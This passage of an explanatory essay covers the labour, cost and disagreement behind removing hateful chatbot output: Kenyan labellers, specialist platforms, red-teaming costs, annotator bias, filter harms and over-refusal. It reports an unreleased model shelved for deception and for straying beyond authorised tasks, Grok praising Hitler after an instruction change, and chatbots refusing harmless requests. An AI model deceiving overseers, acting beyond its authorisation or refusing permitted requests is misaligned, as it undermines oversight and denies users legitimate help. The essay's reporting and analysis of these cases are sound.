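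European workers have since challenged the monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale rejected the allegations and said contributors agree to its practices. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

### Organising

Workers in Kenya have tried to win changes by organizing as well as by going to court. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge documents the creation of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that moderators who had worked on TikTok, Meta's platforms and ChatGPT were making demands together that year. The alliance made sense because the same outsourcing firm might assign people to a social network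 one year and a chatbot the next.

Sama later adopted a written policy that allowed staff to join a union and bargain collectively, but workers told Fairwork that they were still afraid to organise. The company gave no permanent contracts, and between contracts it could "bench" people, leaving them without wages or benefits while they waited for another project. A worker who complained therefore risked losing their income.

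When Fairwork published its assessment, Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could reduce outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge the bill.

### Specialists and red teamers

Some people earn far more for training chatbots. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer called Katya, who clicked on an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to a page run by Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. There she was asked to sit an interview with an AI, which seemed so suspicious that she closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor and did. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of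 what made an answer good.

Specialist work can pay a good hourly rate without providing a dependable income. Katya's project was on hold two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced its cancellation. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. She received her next offer on a Sunday evening and had 45 minutes to join an introductory call.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
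| Labelling for OpenAI at Sama, TIME's figures | $1.32 to $2, after tax |
| The same work, Sama's figures | $1.46 to $3.74, after tax |
| One British AI trainer | $15, or $11.25 with unpaid training included |
| American data workers, median | $15 |
| Copywriting through Mercor, as advertised | From $45 |

Mercor's advertised rate is about 34 times the lowest at Sama, though living costs differ and only the Sama figures are after tax. Companies pay the higher rate for skills that are hard to find, and it has little to do with danger. Katya was writing about ordinary questions, while the people at Sama read about torture and murder. Being willing to read abuse for a living doesn't seem to raise pay nearly as much as having scarce skills.

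Ganguli and colleagues report that the red teamers in Anthropic's 2022 study, who dealt with offensive material on purpose, mostly enjoyed the task. They could choose what to talk about and stop when they wanted, and they earned at least California's minimum wage. Many may also have enjoyed outwitting a machine, which is a different experience from reading a stranger's account of child abuse.

Choice probably helps protect people, but the comparison between Anthropic and Sama cannot establish this, because pay, country, hours and material differed too. People who disliked red teaming could also leave, so those who stayed were likely to be the ones who enjoyed it.

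### Which protections seem to help

The most direct protection is a limit on how many harmful passages a worker reads. In one of OpenAI's experiments, about 40% of the passages that its classifier selected for annotators were undesired in some way. At that rate, someone who labelled 70 passages in a shift would read 28 undesired ones, and someone who labelled 250 would read 100. A limit on hours alone would treat those two shifts as equal. The dispute over the workload at Sama also shows why a client needs to check for itself how many passages workers label.

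Whether an opt-out helps depends on what happens to the worker who uses it. At Sama, leaving explicit material meant losing the $70 bonus, and insecure contracts give people a reason to accept whatever work is available. An opt-out would be more credible if the worker could move to another project at the same pay. Advance notice has a similar weakness, since workers who know what the material contains may still be unable to afford to turn it down.

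The bonus is a form of hazard pay. It was worth 35 to 39 cents an hour to someone who worked 20 to 22 nine-hour shifts a month. Hazard pay compensates people for a risk without reducing it, and it can keep them in a job they would otherwise leave. The labellers' reaction when Sama withdrew the work suggests that some needed the money enough to carry on.

Counselling can fail for practical reasons. In 2025 Sama's workers told Fairwork that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time. It also added work-related mental health conditions to its illness policy and gave private health insurance to workers on fixed-term contracts, but not to casual workers. Fairwork awarded Sama a point for safe working conditions partly because of these measures. The point is evidence of better rules, but Fairwork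 did not measure whether workers slept better or had fewer intrusive memories as a result.

Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator, has designed a mental health programme for data workers as part of the Data Workers' Inquiry. Her experience in both jobs makes the programme a promising one to test. A company could offer it to some teams several months before others, keep pay and workload the same for all of them, and compare their symptoms. It could test different daily limits in the same way.

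Companies already use language models instead of annotators for some labelling. The annotators they replace no longer have to read hateful text, but they also lose the income, as some of Sama's workers did when the OpenAI project ended. Fairwork is trying to change the conditions of the remaining work through a certification scheme. It asks client companies to put labour standards in their suppliers' contracts, then sends auditors back after one or two years to check whether the suppliers have followed them.

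## What the work costs and how long it takes

AI companies do not publish a separate budget for removing hateful output. A few have published how many answers people ranked or how many attacks they made, and reporters and researchers have found some of the prices, so the cost of particular projects can be estimated. The basic sum is:

cost = items × people per item × hours per item × hourly rate

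Workers may label passages, rank pairs of answers or try to provoke the chatbot. If three people each label the same 10,000 passages, spend a minute on each passage and cost the company $12.50 an hour each, the job costs $6,250. But the company may need to repeat it for every combination of language, category of abuse and version of the model. With eight languages, five categories and four versions, it would do the job 160 times and pay $1 million.

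Few companies would pay the full multiple, because some of the work can be reused. A label on a racist web page is still valid when the company trains a new model. Rankings of a model's answers go out of date faster, since the next version writes different answers.

### Labels from Sama

A nine-hour shift at Sama cost OpenAI $112.50, at the $12.50 an hour that Perrigo reported. The contracts provided for about $200,000, but Sama ended them early, and OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at that rate. The number of passages that covered depends on the pace of work, which Sama and its workers dispute.

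| Passages per shift | Cost per passage | Passages for $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70, according to Sama | $1.61 | 93,000 |
| 150, the workers' lower figure | $0.75 | 200,000 |
| 250, the workers' higher figure | $0.45 | 333,000 |

Perrigo wrote that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. That fits the pace Sama reported better than the pace the workers reported, but it does not settle the dispute. If several people labelled each passage, the total number of readings would be far higher than the number of passages. The hours are also puzzling, because 12,000 hours shared among three dozen people comes to 37 shifts each, although the project lasted about five months. Sama said the rate also covered quality analysts and team leaders, so it may have billed only for the junior labellers' time, and some of those labellers may have had other projects.

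One of the three teams worked on hate speech. If the teams were the same size, labelling hate speech cost OpenAI about $50,000. This estimate is rough, but few others separate the cost of labelling hate speech from the cost of the rest of the work.

The $150,000 doesn't include any of the work OpenAI did itself. Its staff wrote the rules, audited labels and trained the classifier, and training also takes computing power. They also had to handle labellers' questions. In March 2022, one labeller asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

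Labelling text by hand costs much more than scanning it with a filter trained on such labels. In *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques*, Albergotti (2022) reported that the moderation company Hive charged about 25 cents to scan 1,000 items automatically. At that price, scanning a million passages would have cost $250, compared with $450,000 to label them by hand at Sama's lowest rate. Hive's chief executive estimated that scanning with generative AI would cost about 100 times as much as with the older software. That estimate is now out of date, and OpenAI lets outside developers use its own classifier for free.

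### Attacks on Anthropic's models

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their red teamers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At those rates, the 38,961 conversations cost about $58,000 to $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. Workers considered about 35% of these attempts successful, so each success cost roughly $4.30 to $5.40. Hate and discrimination were only one of the common targets, so only part of this money went to hate-related attempts.

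The total is approximate because the 17 workers from Upwork earned $20 an hour instead, but the difference is minor. Workers could complete at least two sets an hour, so all the attempts took at most about 3,900 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Paying $20 for each of those hours would have cost Anthropic at most about $78,000.

Research staff probably cost Anthropic much more than the red teamers did. The study has 36 authors, and a year's salary for one of them could easily exceed what all 324 red teamers earned together. Their total pay also excludes Amazon's commission, the cost of the reviewers who checked a sample of the attempts, and the computing power for twelve models.

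Finding failures becomes more expensive as a model improves. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a model it released that year, describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers, outside vendors and specialists in fields such as civil rights and election fraud. Over several rounds of testing and retraining the smallest version, the number of prompts each tester wrote per hour that produced a reply breaking Meta's rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45. If a tester costs $20 an hour, the cost of finding one failure would have risen from about $11 to $44. These figures cover every kind of forbidden content, and Meta gave no separate rate for hate.

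A fixed test is cheaper. Meta wrote about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three annotators rate each of a model's answers, or roughly 6,000 ratings per model. At two minutes a rating and Sama's hourly rate, those ratings would cost about $2,500. The prompts can be reused, so each additional model would need only new ratings.

### Ranking answers by the million

Ranking answers for Llama 2 was a much larger job. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, more than eight times as many as in the two Anthropic collections it listed for reference. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one. The answers averaged 234 tokens, so reading both would take about a minute and a half. If each comparison took three minutes in total, they would have taken about 71,000 hours, or 35 working years.

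Meta did not publish what it paid, and outside estimates vary widely. *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the price of one human preference at about $5 to $20, and of one from an AI model at less than a cent. Lambert is a researcher who has bought human data for AI projects. *The Economics of Alignment*, a post by jmamath on a personal blog, assumes 30 to 67 cents for a human comparison.

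| Price of one comparison | Cost of Llama 2's comparisons | Hourly cost at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under $0.01, from an AI model | Under $14,000 | Not applicable |
| $0.30 to $0.67 | $425,000 to $950,000 | $6 to $13 |
| $5 to $20 | $7.1 million to $28.4 million | $100 to $400 |

The last column helps to explain the gap. The blog's prices are close to the rate OpenAI paid Sama, which would come to 63 cents for three minutes, and are plausible for simple choices by outsourced workers. The higher prices are more than wages alone would come to for simple choices, so they probably include quality control and the vendor's margin. Meta's annotators may also have spent much longer than three minutes on each comparison, particularly in long conversations.

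These figures are uncertain. Lambert first estimated that the ranking data for Llama 2 cost about $20 million. He lowered this to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had overlooked that each conversation contained about four turns. The corrected estimate works out to $5.64 per comparison.

Only a small part of that money can have been spent on reducing hateful output. In one experiment, Meta trained Llama 2 on about 900,000 examples about helpfulness and up to 100,000 about safety. If safety also took a tenth of the $8 million, it cost $800,000. Meta divided unsafe content into three broad categories, and the one that included discrimination also covered self-harm, eating disorders and defamation. If the three categories shared the money equally, that one took about $270,000, of which hate was only a part. This is a guess based on another guess, but the true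 figure would have to be many times larger for hate to be a major part of the bill.

Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. At $5.64 per comparison, Meta would have paid about $31 for each one that directly showed the model the difference between a safe answer and an unsafe one. The others still had some value, since one hateful answer can be much worse than another.

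Meta stopped buying written answers for Llama 2 after 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 human examples with the model's own writing and found that the model often did as well. For safety training, Meta collected a few thousand written examples, then switched entirely to having people rank the model's answers. *Llama 2* reports that ranking saved time and money.

For later models, even the number of comparisons is hard to find. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, contrasts Llama 2's figure with Meta's general statement that it had improved the quantity and quality of the data for Llama 3. Meta added that models had generated most of that training data. In Interconnects, Lambert guesses that all training after pretraining cost $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, even though the amount of preference data was similar.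 He attributes the increase to factors such as larger models and a team of about 200 people. A company's training costs can therefore rise considerably without annotators doing more work.

Buyers also throw away some of the work they pay for. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides settle the instructions. If a company discards a quarter of the comparisons it buys, each one it keeps costs a third more than the contract's price per comparison.

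### What the data companies earn

Firms that sell human data to AI companies have revenues in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Scale AI had about $870 million in revenue in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

Mercor, the platform that connects companies with professionals, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from AI model developers. The Information got these figures from a financial document it obtained, and 茄子 (2026) summarized them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In November, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that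 it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

These totals cover all kinds of training data, and much of the growth seems to have little to do with hate. At Mercor, lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers assess answers on subjects such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and difficult programming. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that specialists on such platforms can earn $150 an hour or more. At $150 an hour, one minute of work costs $2.50, more than OpenAI paid Sama per passage.

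Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which came to roughly $410 million in that half-year. A junior labeller at Sama took home, after tax, about 11% of the hourly rate OpenAI paid the company. Because the workers' share can differ widely between companies, a client's spending is not a reliable basis for estimating their pay.

Zhu and Kang estimate that companies spent 3.1 times as much on human data in 2024 as on computing power for training leading models. Their comparison favours a high ratio because it counts the revenue of the main data companies but only the computing used in the final training runs of a handful of models. It leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. Their examples also concern expensive data, whose price is a poor guide to the cost of labelling an insult. For a model that writes database queries, they put 600 expert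 annotations at $60,000, or $100 each, and computing at $360.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that they write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that wage, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate does not include the cost of cleaning the text.

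Reading is faster than writing, but paying people to read all of a model's training data would still cost billions of dollars. Reading the training data of DeepSeek's V4 models would take 1.6 billion hours, which would cost about $6 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's wage and $20 billion at Sama's rate. A company would spend an estimated $50,000 on hate labels for a filter, and even 100 times that amount is less than a thousandth of $6 billion.

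### How long a round of work takes

Hiring more people can shorten some of the work, but many steps have to happen in order. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes a purchase of preference data by the AI company Hugging Face, where Lambert worked at the time. The vendor delivered the data in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks were for calibration, and the team hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. But the team wasn't ready to use the data well, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it did not trust. Vendors also have limited staff, so buyers have to book the most sought-after specialists weeks ahead.

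Meta collected its rankings for Llama 2 in weekly batches too, and Lambert counts 14 stages. If the 71,000 hours were spread evenly over 14 weeks, Meta would have needed about 127 full-time annotators. Hiring 1,800 people to finish in one week would not have produced the same result, because the later batches depended on models that Meta had trained with the earlier ones. Each round of training changed the model's answers, and the reward model became less accurate unless annotators ranked some of the new answers.

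Meta tested Llama 2 while still training it. The company says training took place between January and July 2023, and it released the model on 18 July. Red teamers attacked successive internal versions over several months, and Meta used their findings to train each new version. The time between the end of training and release would therefore greatly understate the time spent on safety.

GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. Those seven months included further training and tests for many risks, such as help with chemical weapons, so they do not show how long the work on hate took. Workers at Sama delivered labels for OpenAI's filter from November 2021 to March 2022, and ChatGPT came out eight months later. OpenAI did not say how much of that time it needed to build and test the filter.

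### Faster testing, then slower releases

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Some people testing o3, a model trained to reason before answering, had less than a week before its planned release. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. The newspaper's sources worried mainly about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which can take specialists a long time to uncover. Automated tests for hateful text can run much faster, but people still need time to look for abuse the tests miss.

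In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI stated that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Neither problem concerns hateful language, so the delay is not evidence that removing hateful output now takes longer.

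## Why people disagree about what counts as hateful

Annotators don't all agree on what is hateful, and hiring more of them doesn't change that. Some disagreements come from haste or vague instructions, but others come from people who understood the task and hold different views about swearing, religion or race. A filter usually learns from a single label per passage, so somebody has to decide whose view that label records.

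### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of passages to which two annotators give the same label. This share is misleading when hate is rare, for the same reason that random audits of labels told OpenAI little. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used as many "hateful" labels as before but assigned them at random. As with Fleiss's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance. Suppose Ann and Ben both label the same 100 passages.

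| | Ben: hateful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: hateful | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Ann: harmless | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 88 passages, so p_o is 0.88. By chance, both would say "hateful" 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14) and both would say "harmless" 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86), so p_e is 0.76. Kappa is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.24, or 0.50. This much lower figure is fairer than 88%, because they agreed on only 8 of the 20 passages that at least one of them called hateful.

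Kappa also depends on how common hate is in the sample. If Ann and Ben still disagreed on 12 of the 100 passages but each called 50 of them hateful, kappa would be 0.76. A project that selects passages likely to be hateful can therefore report a higher kappa than the same people would reach on ordinary text.

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and can also handle missing labels and answers such as "unsure".

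Published values for agreement on what counts as hate speech are mostly moderate, and some are very low. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 56 people judged tweets about the European refugee crisis. Showing some of them a definition of hate speech first did not reliably improve agreement. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports separate values for English and French, and *AfriHate* (2025) covers tweets in 15 languages and dialects spoken in Africa. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives the value for HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts.

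| Labels | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee tweets, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* | Alpha | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| HateXplain, according to *Beyond Majority Voting* | Kappa | 0.46 |
| Language model output, Welbl and colleagues | Alpha | 0.49 |
| English texts, *Explain the Flag* | Alpha | 0.54 |
| French texts, *Explain the Flag* | Alpha | 0.74 |
| African tweets, *AfriHate* | Kappa | 0.46 to 0.81 |

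Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. Only the French alpha in the table reaches 0.66. Actual agreement may be lower than the table suggests, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that many hate-speech studies report no agreement score.

### How identity and politics affect the ratings

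A kappa of 0.5 does not show who disagreed with whom. To study such disagreement, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African-American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set measuring resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

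People who scored high on that set were much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist. The correlation was −0.57, so this attitude accounts for about a third of the variation between raters (0.57² = 0.33). The correlation with conservative politics was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth. The rater's race mattered less. Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and white participants gave them 3.59.

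The finding about racist beliefs is partly circular, because people seldom call a statement racist if they agree with it. But it still means a company that never asks about its annotators' attitudes can't know how much those attitudes have shaped its labels.

A follow-up with 571 posts and 173 raters found that conservatives were also more likely to rate posts in African-American English as offensive or racist, though the effect was weaker. White raters did not judge the dialect more harshly than Black raters did, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

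*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that Republicans and conservatives labeled posts about US elections as hate speech more often than others did. The effect was small, but its direction fits the idea that people more readily notice hostility aimed at their own side.

Nationality also affects what people consider hateful. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), people in five countries judged the same memes. Chinese raters called about 63% of them hateful, and American raters 51%. Raters within each country also disagreed, with agreement scores (alpha) between 0.39 and 0.47, so a company could not resolve the disagreement by writing one rulebook per country. A shared language doesn't remove the differences either. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), labels from different English-speaking countries matched about 79% of the time, clearly less often than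 labels from randomly formed groups of raters.

Those studies mostly concern what people post online. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers had 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity as far as possible, rate every conversation. They excluded 19 of these raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

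Google's in-house safety specialists had labelled the same conversations, and their verdict differed from the majority of the crowd in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the specialist called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. "Unsafe" also covered misinformation and other faults, so these were not all disputes about hate. The specialists also write the company's guidelines, so they naturally find more breaches of them. The comparison shows that a company can get quite different labels depending on whether it pays specialists or crowdworkers, but it does not show that the specialists were right.

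Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (*Are we chasing ghosts?*, 2026) reanalysed the DICES ratings and two other collections, including the one from the follow-up by Sap and colleagues. They looked for comments that split raters into opposing camps. Gender and race consistently helped explain the splits, and the gaps were wider between groups that differed more, such as very religious and irreligious people. But when a comment had only five or six ratings, some splits matched no possible grouping of the raters. They estimate that a comment needs up to 20 ratings for a reliable answer.

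That many ratings would be expensive. A DICES rater typically spent two minutes on a conversation, so the 104 raters whose work was kept needed about 1,200 hours for 350 conversations. At $15 an hour, the median wage for American data workers, that comes to $52 per conversation, compared with $1.50 for three raters.

### What a majority vote discards

When a passage has three ratings, most projects keep the majority label and discard the rest, which removes many of the raters' mistakes. If the DICES pool is typical, about one rater in seven does careless work.

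The vote removes sincere minority opinions in the same way. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to the group a passage attacks, and only those annotators recognise the insult. With three annotators chosen at random, the chance that a majority recognises it is 2.8%. With five, the chance falls to 0.9%, so paying for a bigger panel would make the label less likely to record the insult.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Direct measurements show a smaller effect. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap was statistically significant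 but small, and the dataset covered positive and negative sentiment, not hate speech. Differences by gender and political group were not significant.

Majority voting also makes labels inconsistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences containing the same phrase may go to different annotators. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, the filter learns from contradictory examples, even though every annotator was consistent. They instead trained a program to predict each annotator's label separately and took a vote only at the end. On seven tasks, including hate speech detection, this did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also indicates which passages people would disagree about, so a company could send those to a human reviewer.

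In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2022) let the user of a filter choose whose opinions count. Their program learns how each annotator tends to rate comments, then predicts the verdict of a chosen jury, such as one with six women and six men. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to pick juries. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data would have supplied, and this changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

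Gordon and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, but only 0.73 once the test took account of the people who had been outvoted. On this scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so the drop is a reason for caution about claims of near-perfect filters. Using a jury doesn't remove the disagreement, but it makes somebody responsible for choosing the jurors, whereas a majority vote counts whoever signed up for the work.

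### What filters did to the groups they should protect

Biased labels can make a filter harm the people it is supposed to protect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, name two causes. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. And because so much abuse is directed at minorities, programs learn to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse, much as OpenAI's classifier did with "all immigrants".

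Researchers detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: by training it further on non-toxic comments, by two methods of steering it while it writes, and by generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority.

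Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on the white-aligned equivalent. After detoxification with one steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. No company would release a model in that state, but the gap grew with the strength of detoxification under every method for which Xu and colleagues measured it. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also noticed that the detoxified models tended to change the subject when given the start of a tweet in African-American English.

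Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found similar losses and showed that the usual toxicity score was an unreliable measure of progress. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried several ways to make it less toxic. The strictest data filter removed 78% of the documents. When the model had 25 attempts to continue a harmless opening, this filter and another on the model's output cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 1%.

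Those percentages came from Perspective, so the researchers also had contractors from Google's internal labelling service rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters for each continuation. The raters confirmed that the treatments reduced toxicity. But after strong treatment, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A company that kept trying to lower the score would increasingly have been training its model not to mention gay people.

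The strictly filtered model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The original model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made it worse at predicting the ones about women. Among ethnic groups, prediction worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. Worse prediction doesn't necessarily mean worse answers for users, so these results suggest possible harm but don't measure it.

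The Perspective software still rated the filtered model as more toxic when it continued tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English, with toxic results for 22% and 14% of prompts respectively. Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both.

Both studies used small models without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Companies also now rely more on training with preferred answers than on the methods Xu and colleagues tested. The filters have improved less. Tests by Stranisci and colleagues showed that current guardrails are still harsher on sentences about transgender people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic detectors on a representative sample of tweets. Of the 0.5% that the best detectors scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they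 contained profanity or aggression but did not attack a protected group. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate but also flagged a lot of harmless text.

Dialect can also affect how a chatbot judges a speaker, and a toxicity filter would not detect this effect when the answer contains no abuse.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmless request, is the equivalent of a filter's false alarm. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A chatbot may also refuse a user who asks about the history of a slur or how to answer a racist relative.

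Developers test whether a chatbot refuses too much by giving it harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of these, including questions about how to kill a computer process, along with 200 unsafe requests. Companies now often publish results for both kinds of request. Anthropic's system cards, for instance, give the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely and the share of harmless ones that it refuses. Neither figure is much use alone, since a model could get a perfect score on the first by refusing every request.

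A chatbot with a low average over-refusal rate can still refuse a large share of the harmless requests about one group. Suppose 1% of harmless requests mention Islam, and a chatbot refuses 15% of those but no others. Its over-refusal rate would be only 0.15%. A company would have to publish the rate for each group to reveal the disparity.

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, also depends on what counts as harmless. One rater may consider a joke about a religion a fair request while another considers it an insult, so the disagreement that affects the labels also affects the two scores.

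### Whose standards should apply

Some campaigners and researchers believe that companies remove too little. Their best argument is that every failure harms the people under attack, and that companies could afford to do better. Tonneau and colleagues examined tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. They estimate that software could pick out the posts most likely to be hateful for human reviewers, and that this could cut users' exposure to hate in English by 80%, at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and scores chatbots on how they handle it, also wants AI companies to do more.

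One objection to stricter enforcement is that it also removes more legitimate speech. Tonneau and colleagues accept this for software that acts alone, so their plan depends on human reviewers. Human review works less well for chatbots, because a chatbot answers within seconds, in a private conversation, and no reviewer could read each answer first. An AI company that wants less hateful output has to adjust the model or the filter, and then deal with the false alarms.

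Critics on the other side hold that companies impose one set of values on everyone or suppress lawful speech. The research on annotators gives them a serious argument. If ratings vary with politics, any single label favors one side, and a few companies are choosing that side for more than a billion users without a vote. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites as a counterexample an image generator that changed the race of America's founders. The order covers government purchases and does not set rules for chatbots the public uses.

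Musk's company xAI says its chatbot Grok should seek the truth above all. In July 2025, the company's published instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

One reply is that neutrality requires judgments too. The order itself classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, which many people would dispute. Another is that loosening a rule can let through much more than the company intended. Grok was praising Hitler on X within days of that change to its instructions, and xAI apologised and withdrew the line. The episode doesn't refute the case for fewer refusals, because a model can discuss unwelcome evidence without admiring Hitler. Calling output "lawful" also settles little in the United States, where the law permits most racist insults and few businesses would want a chatbot that produces them.

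Another proposal is to let the communities under attack write the rules. They are harmed both when outsiders miss insults and when filters silence them, and they know things that a company's staff do not, as the Filipino prompt about the Badjao in Cohere's collection illustrates. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did when they wrote the positions for their 80 answers.

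Members of the same community disagree about what counts as hateful. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed and now use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride. Their agreement, measured by alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and only 0.06 for the n-word, which is barely better than chance. Interviews suggested that personal history explained part of the disagreement.

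Those numbers come from very few people, recruited through networks of AI researchers, and from words chosen because their meaning depends on the speaker, so they are not evidence that Black or gay people disagree about threats. But they do mean that a company can't hire three members of a community and treat the majority opinion among them as the community's. The study also supports the complaint behind the proposal. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' judgments when the annotators assumed that the writer was an outsider, so a filter built on Perspective would tend to misclassify what people write when they use those words among themselves.

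The three camps disagree most about jokes, reclaimed slurs and contested political claims, and less about the most extreme material. Tonneau and colleagues report that their annotators agreed most about the most extreme hate speech, and that public support for acting against it is also broadest. A company could reasonably apply one fixed rule to calls for violence against a group and let users or communities adjust the rules for milder material.

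## What remains in the model after training

After a company sets a rule about hateful output, it usually fine-tunes the model to follow it. Fine-tuning makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but it has no step that finds and deletes what the model learned from abusive text. A chatbot that never insults anyone in ordinary use may therefore still be capable of abuse, and an unusual prompt or later training can trigger it.

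### Why a penalised answer never reaches zero

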